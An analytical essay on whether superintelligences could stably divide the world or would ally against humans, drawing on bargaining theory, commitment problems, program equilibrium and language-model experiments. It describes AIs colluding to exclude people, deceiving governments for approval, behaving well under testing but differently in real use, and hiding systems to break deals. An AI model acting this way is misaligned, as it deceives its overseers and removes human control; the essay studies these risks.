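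### A coalition without people

Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences could keep a balance of power among themselves that excludes humans, because they could verify one another's reasoning or jointly build systems they all trusted, which humans could not do. The technology executive Adam D'Angelo objected that prosecutors and defense lawyers also understand each other better than they understand the public, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied that lawyers could not easily exterminate everyone else.

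Hanson was more hopeful about law, suggesting that if robots use the same laws to keep peace among themselves as they use with people, humans could live comfortably on their property, like retirees in a foreign country. Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) answers that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so they would have no reason of their own to preserve laws that also protected people.

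In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Ruthenis (2023) argues that AIs with conflicting goals would work together against people, even without merging or reading each other's code. He was responding to the idea that humans could stay in control by setting misaligned AIs against each other.

In his analogy, a tribe meets two colonial powers. The powers hate each other more than they dislike the tribe, so a clever member of the tribe makes one of them a good offer of help against the other. But the two powers meet many times to discuss trade, treaties and borders before the tribe next meets the one it approached. That power uses the offer to put pressure on its rival, which works out what the tribe is planning and makes a better offer. The tribe loses because it "can't get to the negotiation table" as often as the others.

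Superintelligences could exchange proposals much faster than people could read them. Ruthenis also expects them to see that they could later build a successor whose goals were a weighted sum of their own. People could not safely join that agreement if they could not check whether the successor shared their values. Any of the AIs could help them check, but it would then have to divide the universe with one more party.

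The history of colonies is less one-sided than the analogy suggests. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, declared themselves neutral between the French and the British in 1701 and got gifts and trade from both for about half a century. Both empires wanted their goodwill because the Haudenosaunee had warriors and controlled land between the colonies. They lost much of this leverage after France gave up Canada in 1763. Although the Haudenosaunee were slower to negotiate, they could still bargain while the empires needed something from them.

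A reader replying to Ruthenis expected two coalitions instead of one. AIs that were at least partly aligned would unite around human interests, and the misaligned ones would band together in response, as the Allies and the Axis did in the Second World War. This prediction requires some AIs to be partly aligned, but Ruthenis assumes that none are.

### Whether the deal needs human consent

Much of this dispute depends on whether people can make a deal fail by refusing to cooperate. Suppose the superintelligences still need people to run power stations and chip factories, and people could destroy 10 of the 100 units by refusing. If the superintelligences bargain as a group and split the 10 units saved by cooperation equally with people, people get 5. Once robots can do all the work and people have no other way to cause damage, the same rule gives people nothing.

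Kokotajlo thinks that stage is coming. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". He expected about ten minds to decide almost everything if a handful of companies each ran many copies of a few leading models. He also thought a superintelligence could convert car factories to make robots, at first by coaching ordinary workers over the phone. People would therefore have the most leverage early on, and an agreement made then would have to last after that leverage was gone.

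Even if the AIs need people's consent, those people may not get a fair share, because they may not understand what they are agreeing to. In both endings of *AI 2027*, the AIs cannot replace the world's chips without the approval of the US and Chinese governments. They get it by deceiving both governments in one ending and only the Chinese government in the other.

People could do well without a veto of their own if an aligned superintelligence had one. The others would have to offer it a share whenever they would lose more by fighting it than by sharing, and it could use that share for humanity. This is how people end up with part of the universe in the 2026 story, and it is the strongest form of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case. Yudkowsky and Ruthenis could accept this argument and still expect people to get nothing, because they doubt that any of the systems would be aligned.

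Many safety researchers want an aligned AI system to be "corrigible", meaning that people can shut it down or change how it works. Dai also thinks such a system could not merge with one that is not corrigible in the same way, because the other system would be giving its resources to a successor that people could later shut down or turn against that system's goals. A corrigible system might therefore have to settle for dividing the world while the others merged, and then face a single, stronger rival.

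## Whether a division would survive changes in power

An agreement to divide the world can suit both sides when they make it and still fail later if one side cheats or the balance of power behind it shifts. Economists worked out most of the theory of cheating for cartels, and political scientists most of the theory of shifting power for states, so both theories apply to superintelligences only by analogy.

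### Cheating and elimination

The two hedge funds each kept to one strategy and earned $2 billion a year. Fund A could earn $2.5 billion for one year by entering fund B's strategy, but only about $1.78 billion a year once both funds competed everywhere. A therefore keeps the deal if its discount factor, δ, is at least 0.69. A system that plans centuries ahead should easily meet that threshold.

Hedge funds cannot delete each other, though. Suppose that entering B's strategy also gives A a chance e of eliminating B, after which A earns $4 billion a year from the two strategies. If the attempt fails, they compete everywhere as before. A then keeps the deal only if

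2 ≥ 2.5(1 − δ) + δ[4e + 1.78(1 − e)].

At a discount factor of 0.95, the deal fails once e exceeds about 9 percent. More patience raises this limit only slightly, and never above 10 percent, because a more patient A gives more weight both to the punishment if it fails and to the doubled income if it succeeds.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace. Meeting every day for years doesn't help, because whoever is shot will be dead and unable to retaliate.

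A harsher penalty for a failed attempt helps a deal last much more than patience does. The table shows the largest chance of elimination that the hedge funds' deal could survive.

| What a failed attacker earns each year afterwards | δ = 0.80 | δ = 0.95 | δ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.78 billion (the funds compete everywhere) | 4% | 9% | 10% |
| $1 billion | 29% | 32% | 33% |
| Nothing (retaliation destroys it) | 47% | 49% | 50% |

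However, A has to believe that B would carry out the penalty. Revenge would also harm B, and a system that has just survived an attack might prefer a truce.

The chance of eliminating a rival may also change from year to year. Wiseman (2016), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, studied firms that can go bankrupt and whose financial strength changes at random. Any firm can start a price war that lasts until it or its rivals are gone, and a stronger firm is more likely to survive one. Wiseman proved that, under certain conditions, very patient firms start a price war almost at once and fight until at most one is left.

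For example, suppose two firms share a market worth $100 million a year, and each firm's chance of winning a price war drifts between 30 and 70 percent. A patient firm can wait until its chance reaches 70 percent and then fight. This strategy is worth about $70 million a year on average. Both firms can do this, so each needs about $70 million a year to stay peaceful, but they have only $100 million to share. The weaker firm could promise the stronger one most of the profits, but it would stop paying once it became the stronger one.

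This result does not apply if the two firms together earn much more than either could alone, for example because each serves customers the other would not reach. It also requires that firms can get rid of their rivals. Wiseman mentions a cartel of American railroads in the 1880s as an exception. Courts freed bankrupt railroads from most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices to win business, so bankrupting a competitor did not remove it. Superintelligences with well-hidden backups might be just as hard to remove.

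### When one side is losing ground

A division can also fail even if neither side cheats. Fearon showed that a side may attack simply because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose A and B divide a flow of resources worth 1 each year. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, so the whole flow is worth 10 today. The winner of a war would get the whole flow from then on, and each side would lose a total of 1 by fighting. B now has a 50 percent chance of winning, but next year its chance will fall to 20 percent and stay there.

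If B fights now, it expects 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it keeps the peace, the most A can give it this year is the whole flow, worth 1. Next year A will be stronger and will offer only enough to keep B from fighting, which is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. That is worth 0.9 today because it comes a year later. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.9 to B, so B fights. Both sides would be better off if A could promise B a larger share from next year on, but nothing would make A keep that promise.

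In this example, a fall to below about 43 percent is enough to make B fight, even if it does not fear an attack. Fearon says a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. He thinks this was one reason German leaders risked a general war in 1914, when Russia's army was growing quickly. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise.

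A might demand less than this. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out the most that a rising side could credibly offer. A will never settle for less than it expects from a war, but it might take only that much. With an 80 percent chance of winning, A expects 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 from a war next year, which leaves 3 for B. Peace is then worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to B, less than the 4 it expects from fighting now. In general, Powell finds that bargaining breaks down when a single shift in power is larger than what the two sides together save by not fighting.

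The table shows what peace is worth to B for smaller shifts. Fighting now is worth 4 in every row.

| B's chance of winning from next year | Peace, if A takes as much as it can | Peace, if A takes only what it expects from war |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 4.15 | 5.95 |
| 40% | 3.70 | 5.50 |
| 30% | 2.80 | 4.60 |
| 20% | 1.90 | 3.70 |

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose B's chance falls by 6 percentage points a year for five years, to 20 percent. The two sides can then avoid war even if A always bargains as hard as it can. A gives B 94 percent of the flow in the first year, 70 percent in the fifth and 10 percent after that. B accepts because it gets most of its compensation while it is still strong enough to demand it.

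Patience, which helps against ordinary cheating, makes this problem worse. If the discount factor is 0.99 and each side still loses a tenth of everything at stake in a war, B fights if its chance of winning will fall below about 49 percent. B expects the loss to last forever and cares about future losses almost as much as present ones, so one year's resources cannot make up for it. Superintelligences that care about the distant future might therefore tolerate only very slow changes in power.

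### Unequal growth and first strikes

Self-improvement could shift power faster than it has ever shifted between states. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that one system doubles its capability every five months and another every six. They start with equal capability, and each one's chance of winning a war equals its share of the total. After a year, the slower system's chance is 43.1 percent. On the figures above, peace is worth 3.98 to it and war 4, so this modest difference in growth is just enough to cause a war if the faster system bargains hard.

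A sudden breakthrough would be more dangerous. If one system were about to double its capability overnight, its rival's chance of winning would fall from 50 to 33 percent. A rival that saw this coming would keep the peace only if it expected the leader to show restraint. If the leader's capability were about to quadruple, the rival's chance would fall to 20 percent, and it would not keep the peace even if it expected restraint.

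An advantage to striking first can prevent any stable division, even if neither side is growing. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, and a war would destroy 20 and leave 80 for the winner. A has a 70 percent chance of winning if it attacks first and a 40 percent chance if B does. A will attack unless it gets at least 0.7 × 80 = 56 units. B has a 60 percent chance if it attacks first, so it will attack unless it gets at least 0.6 × 80 = 48. Together they need 104 units to stay peaceful, and there are only 100.

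Powell treats the advantage of striking first as another case of shifting power, since a side that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first. If war destroys 20 percent of everything, no division is stable when striking first improves a side's odds by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys only 5 percent, the threshold falls to about 5 points. A cyberattack that deleted a rival but left its chips and power plants intact would destroy very little, so superintelligences could have trouble keeping the peace even if striking first helped only slightly.

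Fearon doubted that this problem by itself has caused many wars. European leaders in 1914 thought attacking first would give them a large advantage, but they had been at peace for years with the same weapons. He thought it more likely that first-strike advantages leave less room for a deal, which makes other problems harder to solve. He also pointed out that weapons that make both total victory and total defeat more likely can discourage war between states that care most about survival. Superintelligences might share that caution, but they could acquire a new weapon in a day and would not have years of peace with it to reassure them.

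### Strength that a rival cannot see

Suspicion that a rival is growing stronger can be enough to start a war. Suppose A and B split the flow equally, which is worth 5 to B if it lasts. B suspects that A is secretly about to raise its own chance of winning to 80 percent. If B is right, keeping the peace is worth only 1.4 to B, because it gets half the flow this year and very little afterwards. Fighting now is worth 4. Even if A has done nothing, B therefore attacks once it thinks its suspicion has more than about a 28 percent chance of being correct.

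A could try to prove its innocence, but that might mean revealing how it would fight. In Fearon's example, Russian leaders in 1904 were almost sure they would win a war with Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chance at 50 percent if it attacked immediately. Japan knew much more about both armies than Russia did. But Russia had no reason to believe what Japan said about its own strength, and if Japan had explained its plan of attack, that would have helped Russia defend against it.

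A build-up that everyone can see may be safer than a hidden one. The political scientists Debs and Monteiro argue that a state which openly starts a dangerous weapons program invites an attack before the weapons are ready, so it has reason not to start. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains their view that preventive wars come from programs a state might be able to hide.

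AI research is easy to hide. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, satellites can help estimate the capacity of a data center, but it is much harder to tell which algorithms are running inside. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write that civilian and military AI are often technically identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a state's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. Two superintelligences could probably devise better inspections than people can, but they could also find new ways to hide their work.

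### New domains, chips and newcomers

An agreement cannot list what nobody has discovered yet. Two systems might divide the Earth's land and the Sun's energy, and then one might discover a much better way to compute, which the agreement doesn't cover. They could agree in advance to split every discovery by a fixed percentage, but a system that discovered something would gain by keeping it secret.

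Superintelligences could also leave some things undivided. *Collusion at the Extensive Margin* (Byford and Gans, 2014) models firms that agree to stay out of one another's markets. Such an agreement is most likely to last when members have equal shares, because the member with the smallest share has the least to lose by breaking it. If one market is worth far more than the others, giving it to a single member tempts the others to break the agreement. Letting every member compete there removes that temptation. Superintelligences might similarly leave an unusually valuable discovery open to all of them, as long as it could not also serve as a weapon.

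Some domains are dangerous to give away because controlling them increases a system's power in all the others. A system that gives up its chip factories will be weaker in the next negotiation and may have to give up more. Powell discusses the same problem in bargaining over Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. He describes a model of Fearon's in which such concessions do not lead to war if each shifts power only slightly, but war can follow if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts it a lot.

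Energy is probably closer to the safe case, because one more power plant does little to change the balance of power. The only factory able to make the most advanced chips would be more like the mountain pass. Dividing the world by industry, with one system making all the chips, therefore looks riskier than giving each system its own supply of chips and energy.

Byford and Gans conclude that newcomers make an agreement to divide markets harder to keep, because each member then has more markets to raid. Under their formula, using the hedge-fund profits, an agreement requires a discount factor of about 0.8 for groups of two to five and 0.86 for a group of ten. The figure for two is higher than the earlier 0.69 because their model assumes that the fund already in the market expects the raid and cuts its own investment, which leaves more profit for the raider.

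A weak newcomer may be more disruptive than a strong one. In *A Dynamic Oligopoly with Collusion and Price Wars*, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes find that firms have trouble cooperating when one of them falls behind or a newcomer enters with a poor product. A firm that will probably leave the market soon has little to lose by cheating, and its rivals have reason to drive it out.

The threat of newcomers can also hold a group together. In Wiseman's model, a new firm might risk a price war against one established firm but not against several, so a firm that eliminated its partners would lose some protection. Two superintelligences that expected a third to appear might keep their agreement for the same reason, although they could also agree to prevent anyone from building one.

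### The case that no division would last

In one online debate, a skeptic argued that a machine built to make paperclips and another built to make pencils could never agree to disagree. Each would want the whole universe for its own product, so they would inevitably fight a "battle royale" with one survivor. Another participant gave the usual bargaining reply, that a maker of red paperclips and a maker of blue ones could agree on 70 percent red and 30 percent blue, in line with their strength. A third participant made the better objection that each AI would keep scheming to take the other's part after signing.

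The pseudonymous writer A. Nobody argues that a single uncooperative AI would be enough to end all cooperation. If one AI might be built to destroy its rivals, every other AI has to strike first to be safe. The attack would be sudden, and people would see only an advanced AI project failing for no apparent reason. A. Nobody admits that this is speculation, that hidden backups would make a rival hard to eliminate, and that AIs might form alliances.

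The argument also does not explain why the peaceful AIs would attack one another. They would have more reason to join forces against the hostile one, if they could identify it. But if any of them might secretly be hostile, each has to suspect the others, and given the 28 percent threshold, a little suspicion might be enough to make them attack.

Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* makes a similar argument about human governments. If a government believes that a rival will soon have an AI able to take over the world, it has reason to attack first, even if no such AI is possible. To make coexistence possible, the paper recommends a system of checks and balances, like the one in the United States Constitution, in which no member is large enough to dominate and each benefits from keeping the rules. That would suit a world of many small systems better than a world of two or three, where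 one breakthrough could make a member strong enough to ignore the rules.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that a decisive strategic advantage would free a state from every earlier promise. The same would apply to a superintelligence, and this is the hardest objection to answer. A division will last only if each superintelligence's rivals can stop it from gaining such an advantage.

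### Buffers, formulas and deterrence

A buffer is a region that neither side may enter or arm. It gives the victim of a surprise attack more time to respond, which reduces the advantage of striking first. In the earlier first-strike example, suppose a buffer lowers A's chance of winning from 70 to 60 percent when A attacks first and raises it from 40 to 50 percent when B does. A then needs 48 units to stay peaceful and B needs 40. The total is 88, so they could leave up to 12 units unused in the buffer. In space, distance would already act as a buffer, but on Earth an empty zone would do little against an attack through a computer network.

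The systems could also adjust the division by formula as their power changed. For example, they might measure each system's computing power every month and reset the shares. The formula would work best if it favored the declining side, since peace can survive much larger shifts in power when the rising side shows restraint. But the declining side would still need reason to believe that its rival would follow the formula after growing stronger. Tying shares to measured strength also gives each side an incentive to build up whatever the formula measures.

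Instead of promising restraint, a rising system could hand over some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers sometimes did this and called it "compensation". A state that gained territory let its rivals make gains too, so that they had less reason to attack it. A superintelligence could share a new algorithm or give its rival more chips. In the main example, A would have to give B enough to keep B's chance of winning at about 43 percent or more. B would not have to trust A later, because it would already have the chips. However, a system cannot share an algorithm that it has to keep secret from third parties, and the rival would want to know that it was getting everything.

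Deterrence works by making war too damaging to be worth winning. In the shifting-power example, B accepts any fall in its chances of winning if a war would reduce its payoff by 4 or more, because fighting now would then be worth no more than taking the whole flow for one year. Retaliation can also reduce the prize for a successful attack. If the losing hedge fund could ruin half of the combined $4 billion a year before it was eliminated, the winner would get hardly more by eliminating it than by keeping the deal.

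In his chapter of the book by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that advanced AI will not end this kind of deterrence between nuclear powers, because an attack that disarmed a rival completely would be extremely complex and nobody could test it in real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off any network. In the same book, Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so a state could attack because it feared a disarming strike that was technically impossible. Superintelligences might have more accurate beliefs, but the weapons they worried about would also be more capable than those Fearon considered.

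States might also deter one another from building a superintelligence at all. Under a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, rivals would sabotage any project that got too far ahead. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built a superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would attack American AI projects effectively, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen.

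The difficulties Delaney describes would also apply to superintelligences. No clear line separates acceptable progress from a threat, so a system could add computing power a little at a time without giving its rivals an obvious moment to act. He replies that vague threats can still deter, and that small acts of sabotage can show where the limits are before anyone uses larger ones. He also thinks such an arrangement would need good inspections to last, because each side would otherwise worry about a secret breakthrough.

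Even successful deterrence may take too many resources to continue forever. Powell points out that a state may prefer war to paying for defense year after year. Suppose a system has 50 of the 100 units and an even chance of winning a war that destroys 20. The winner would take the remaining 80, so the system expects 40 from fighting, and if it won it would no longer need to guard against its rival. If guarding takes more than a fifth of its share, peace leaves it with less than 40, so it does better to fight.

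### Contact across many domains

Superintelligences that shared a planet would probably meet in many domains, such as energy, chips, computer networks and space. Each could try to deter a breach in one domain by threatening to retaliate in all of them. Economists have long suspected that this kind of threat makes firms that meet in many markets compete less. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, showed that it has this effect only under certain conditions.

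Competing in several markets at once does not make collusion easier to sustain if the markets are identical, as Byford and Gans explain in their summary of the result. A firm that expects punishment in every market will cheat in all of them at once, so the gain from cheating grows as fast as the punishment does.

Meeting in more than one domain can help a division last when the domains differ. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, the deal needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 when a system that encroaches alone gets 5, and at least 0.75 when it gets 9. If two systems with a discount factor of 0.7 met in one domain of each kind, they could divide the first but not the second under separate deals.

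If they agree that a breach in either domain ends the deal in both, a cheater gets 14 in the first round instead of 6, and 2 in each later round. The threshold for the combined deal is (14 − 6)/(14 − 2), or about 0.67, so they can now keep both. This works because their incentive to cooperate in the first domain is strong enough to offset the temptation to cheat in the second. But if their discount factor were 0.6, linking the domains would lose them the first one too.

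Contact in several domains can also help when gains in one domain affect how much a party values gains in another. Spagnolo (1999), in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, studies firms for which each extra dollar of profit matters less than the one before. Such a firm has less reason to cheat in every market at once than the total profit suggests, and is hurt more by being punished in all of them. A superintelligence whose goals need only limited resources would be in a similar position.

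The evidence from real markets is mixed. *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* finds that US airlines that share few routes do not cooperate in setting fares, while those that share many coordinate almost perfectly. Adding shared routes affects coordination only when the airlines already have little or moderate contact. In the European car market, contact seems to have a real but small effect.

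Retaliating everywhere is also dangerous if parties make mistakes. Byford and Gans imagine an overeager manager who enters a rival's market without knowing about the agreement. They find that a proportionate response can preserve more profit than a wider one. Under such a response, if a firm enters a tenth of its rival's markets, the rival enters a tenth of the firm's markets for one period, and then both withdraw.

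Rural Press, an Australian newspaper publisher, drafted a letter to a neighboring publisher that had started selling its paper in one of Rural Press's towns. The letter hinted that Rural Press might expand into the neighbor's area. The neighbor soon left the town, and the courts later fined both companies. The threat worked because Rural Press would still have been there to carry it out, and the neighbor to suffer the consequences. If one attack could eliminate a superintelligence in every domain at once, its power to retaliate in other domains would not deter a rival from attacking.

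### Conditions for a lasting division

If neither side can bind itself to its promises, a division is likely to hold only when:

- Both sides care enough about the future that a quick gain from cheating is not worth the later losses.
- Neither side has more than a small chance of eliminating the other, or a failed attempt would be disastrous for the attacker.
- Power shifts slowly enough for the rising side to compensate the declining side along the way.
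- Striking first improves a side's odds only slightly compared with how much a war would destroy.
- Each side can see the other's strength growing, and can tell an accident from a breach.
- No single discovery, factory or source of energy gives its owner a sudden jump in power, or the sides share it.
- Guarding the division costs each side less than it would expect to lose by fighting.
- The members can admit newcomers or keep them out without giving any member a reason to attack.

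## Whether superintelligences could bind themselves to a promise

Most of these conditions would matter less if two superintelligences could make promises that neither could break. Yudkowsky and the programmer George Hotz disagreed about whether this was possible in a debate in August 2023. Hotz thought no practical AI could solve the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky thought superintelligences could, because they would gain a lot from a solution and would be smart enough to find one.

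Hotz was "99% sure" he was right about complex systems with limited time. He expects AIs to remain "inscrutable weight matrices", the huge tables of numbers inside neural networks, and doubts that such systems could prove anything about each other's behavior. He also said that source code is the last thing he would show someone he was negotiating with. The answer matters to people too, because AIs that cannot trust one another would have trouble uniting against humanity.

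### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program to play for it. Each program can read the other's code before choosing. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) describes Tennenholtz's example of a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In a division agreement, cooperating means keeping to the agreed share and defecting means encroaching. With the payoffs used earlier, two copies of this program get 3 each. If A submits a different program, B's program defects and A gets at most 1, so A has no reason to switch, even though they play only once.

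This kind of cooperation is fragile. If someone adds an irrelevant comment to one copy, or rewrites it in another programming language, the two programs defect against each other. Superintelligences from different companies would never match exactly. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so access to each other's code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what it will do. But if the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another, and neither program ever reaches a decision.

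### Why two proof-seeking programs cooperate

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and otherwise defects. Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as it proves only true statements. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is hard to predict because each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, all of them got it wrong at first.

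The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let X be a statement, such as "both FairBots cooperate", and let □X mean that X has a proof. Löb's theorem is that if a formal system can prove □X → X ("if X has a proof, then X is true"), it can also prove X.

The two FairBots meet this condition. If X had a proof, each FairBot would find that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and X would be true. Anyone can work this out from the two programs without knowing whether X has a proof. Löb's theorem then guarantees that X has a proof, and the FairBots find it and cooperate.

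The short argument behind the theorem uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S has a proof, then X is true."

1. Suppose S has a proof. The system can then prove S and can also prove that S has a proof. Together these give it a proof of X.
2. For the FairBots, a proof of X makes X true. So if S has a proof, X is true.
3. That is exactly what S states, so steps 1 and 2 are themselves a proof of S.
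4. Since S has a proof, X is true.

The two FairBots don't need identical code. They only need to cooperate when they find a proof that the other will.

Small changes to the rule can reverse the result. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. The reasoning is the same as for two FairBots, with cooperation and defection swapped. When one of these programs meets a version of FairBot, it cooperates and FairBot defects.

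Barasz and colleagues preferred a program called PrudentBot, which also requires proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against a program that always cooperates. Superintelligences that worked this way could keep their promises to each other and still exploit anyone who trusted them unconditionally.

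The 2014 results are about idealized agents that can search through infinitely many proofs. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length, and showed that these programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. This partly answers Hotz's point about limited time. But searching every possible text is infeasible, since 50 symbols can form about 10¹⁷⁰ different texts of 100 characters. Duclaux and colleagues used mathematics to work out what their programs would do because running the searches was impractical. A superintelligence would have to find proofs by insight, as mathematicians do, or the side making a promise could supply a proof, which the other side could check much faster than it could find one.

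### From short programs to neural networks

Nobody has proved anything like this about a large neural network, and even ordinary programs have been hard to analyze. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three programs ignored the code and played randomly.

A superintelligence could make its promise checkable by letting a short program, which its rival can read, decide whether to keep it. Hotz is right that nobody can prove that programs in general will keep a promise, but a superintelligence can choose a program that is easy to check. AI is also making proofs easier to produce. In about two months, Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of machine-checked mathematics behind the results of Duclaux and colleagues. However, the short program is only worth trusting if it actually controls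 the superintelligence's weapons and factories, so the rival has to verify that too.

The systems may have only partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can change what it will do without changing what the other sees, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both defect. Testing a system from the outside has this weakness, because the system may behave well in every test but differently when it recognizes that the situation is real.

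In simulations, eight hand-written programs received incomplete information about their opponents. Programs that needed to be at least 50 percent confident in an opponent could cooperate once the information removed 14 percent of their uncertainty about which program they faced. Programs that needed 80 percent confidence required information that removed 48 percent of the uncertainty, and at 47 percent every equilibrium was mutual defection. Programs that required certainty had to know exactly which program they faced. These figures depend on the eight programs and the payoffs, but a more cautious superintelligence would probably also need to know more about its rival before cooperating.

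### Showing one program and running another

A could show B the source code of a FairBot and run a different program. Even if A shows B its real source code, that may not be enough. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can insert a back door that appears nowhere in the source. B therefore needs evidence about the machine itself.

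Phones partly solve this problem with a protected component that holds a secret key the main software cannot read, and uses the key to certify which software the phone is running. This would help B only if B trusted the maker of A's chips. To establish that trust, the two systems could make the chips together, or each could take apart a random sample of the other's chips.

Neither method would show that A has no other computers. A hidden second system could break the deal on A's behalf even if the system that made the promise kept it. To rule this out, B would have to search everywhere A might have hidden a computer, which is much harder than checking a program.

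Hotz's worry about revealing source code is easier to deal with. Both sides could send negotiating programs to a sealed computer that releases only the final agreement and then erases everything else. They could also use zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a program has some property without revealing the program. But each side would still have to show that the program in question was the one actually in control.

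A promise also has to hold after upgrades. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists, as one of the difficulties with program equilibrium, that code can change after it is inspected. A superintelligence that improved itself every week would have to show each time that the new version would keep the deal. If it stopped improving so that its rival could keep checking it, it might fall behind. The two could agree not to install a new version until the other has checked it, but then the slower checker would limit how fast both can improve.

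Outsiders might also talk a system out of its promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested language models in a scripted workplace chat. Larger models dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to, even if they had promised someone else. Smaller models kept a promise even after the person they had made it to said they no longer had to. A superintelligence would presumably understand whose permission it needed, but in this test greater capability did not make promises more reliable.

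### Language models that read each other's programs

Language models can estimate what a program will do without proving it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as "approximate interpreters" to make program equilibrium practical.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the code had no comments or informative class names, and 84 percent when every name was meaningless. Newer models would probably do better, but an error rate of about one in eight is far too high for a decision that could get a superintelligence destroyed.

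In a second experiment, pairs of agents running the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each of the ten runs had ten stages. At each stage, both agents submitted a new program after seeing their opponent's previous one. Some agents had instructions to maximize their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first stage. In later stages, the agents mostly adapted to what had happened before. Two superintelligences facing a single decisive choice would have no earlier stages to learn from.

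Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated what would happen if more successful types of agent became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents that simply maximized their score replaced both types.

Glass used nine strategies written in English instead of code. For all 81 combinations of giver and receiver, Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and decided whether the giver would split a prize or keep it. The seven strategies that took the receiver's strategy into account all scored higher than always sharing and always taking. Always taking came last, and only the strategy that always shared gave it anything. But the scoring made sharing a small sacrifice, since with a prize of 60, receiving one share made up for giving about five. The players also could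 not lie about their strategies, because Claude applied the same text that the other players could see.

Players who think alike may be able to cooperate without reading each other's strategies, since each can expect the other to reach the same decision. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), nine models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after seeing a score for how similar they were to the other player. Six models went from never cooperating at a score of 0 percent to always cooperating at 100 percent, and most of the change came by a score of 60 to 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent, but never at the highest scores. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that were only random noise, so a rival might be able to get them to cooperate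 by making up a score.

### The race to commit first

The ability to make binding promises also creates a danger. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents may rush to commit themselves before their rivals do, sometimes with disastrous results.

In the earlier example with 100 units, A expects 56 from a war and B expects 24. Suppose A visibly binds itself to reject any share below 75. B can then accept 25 or fight for an expected 24, so it accepts. If B moves first and binds itself to offer A no more than 57, A accepts, leaving B with 43. Each side gets 18 more units by going first than by going second. If both commit at the same time, their demands of 75 and 43 add up to 118, and they end up at war.

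Kokotajlo was describing agents that choose only by expected consequences and do not care whether someone's past malice caused their bad options. B reasons this way when it accepts 25. A would have less reason to make such demands of a rival known to refuse them, but a policy of refusing is also a commitment, and A might already have made its own. A superintelligence might even commit before meeting its rival, based on how it predicts the rival would respond.

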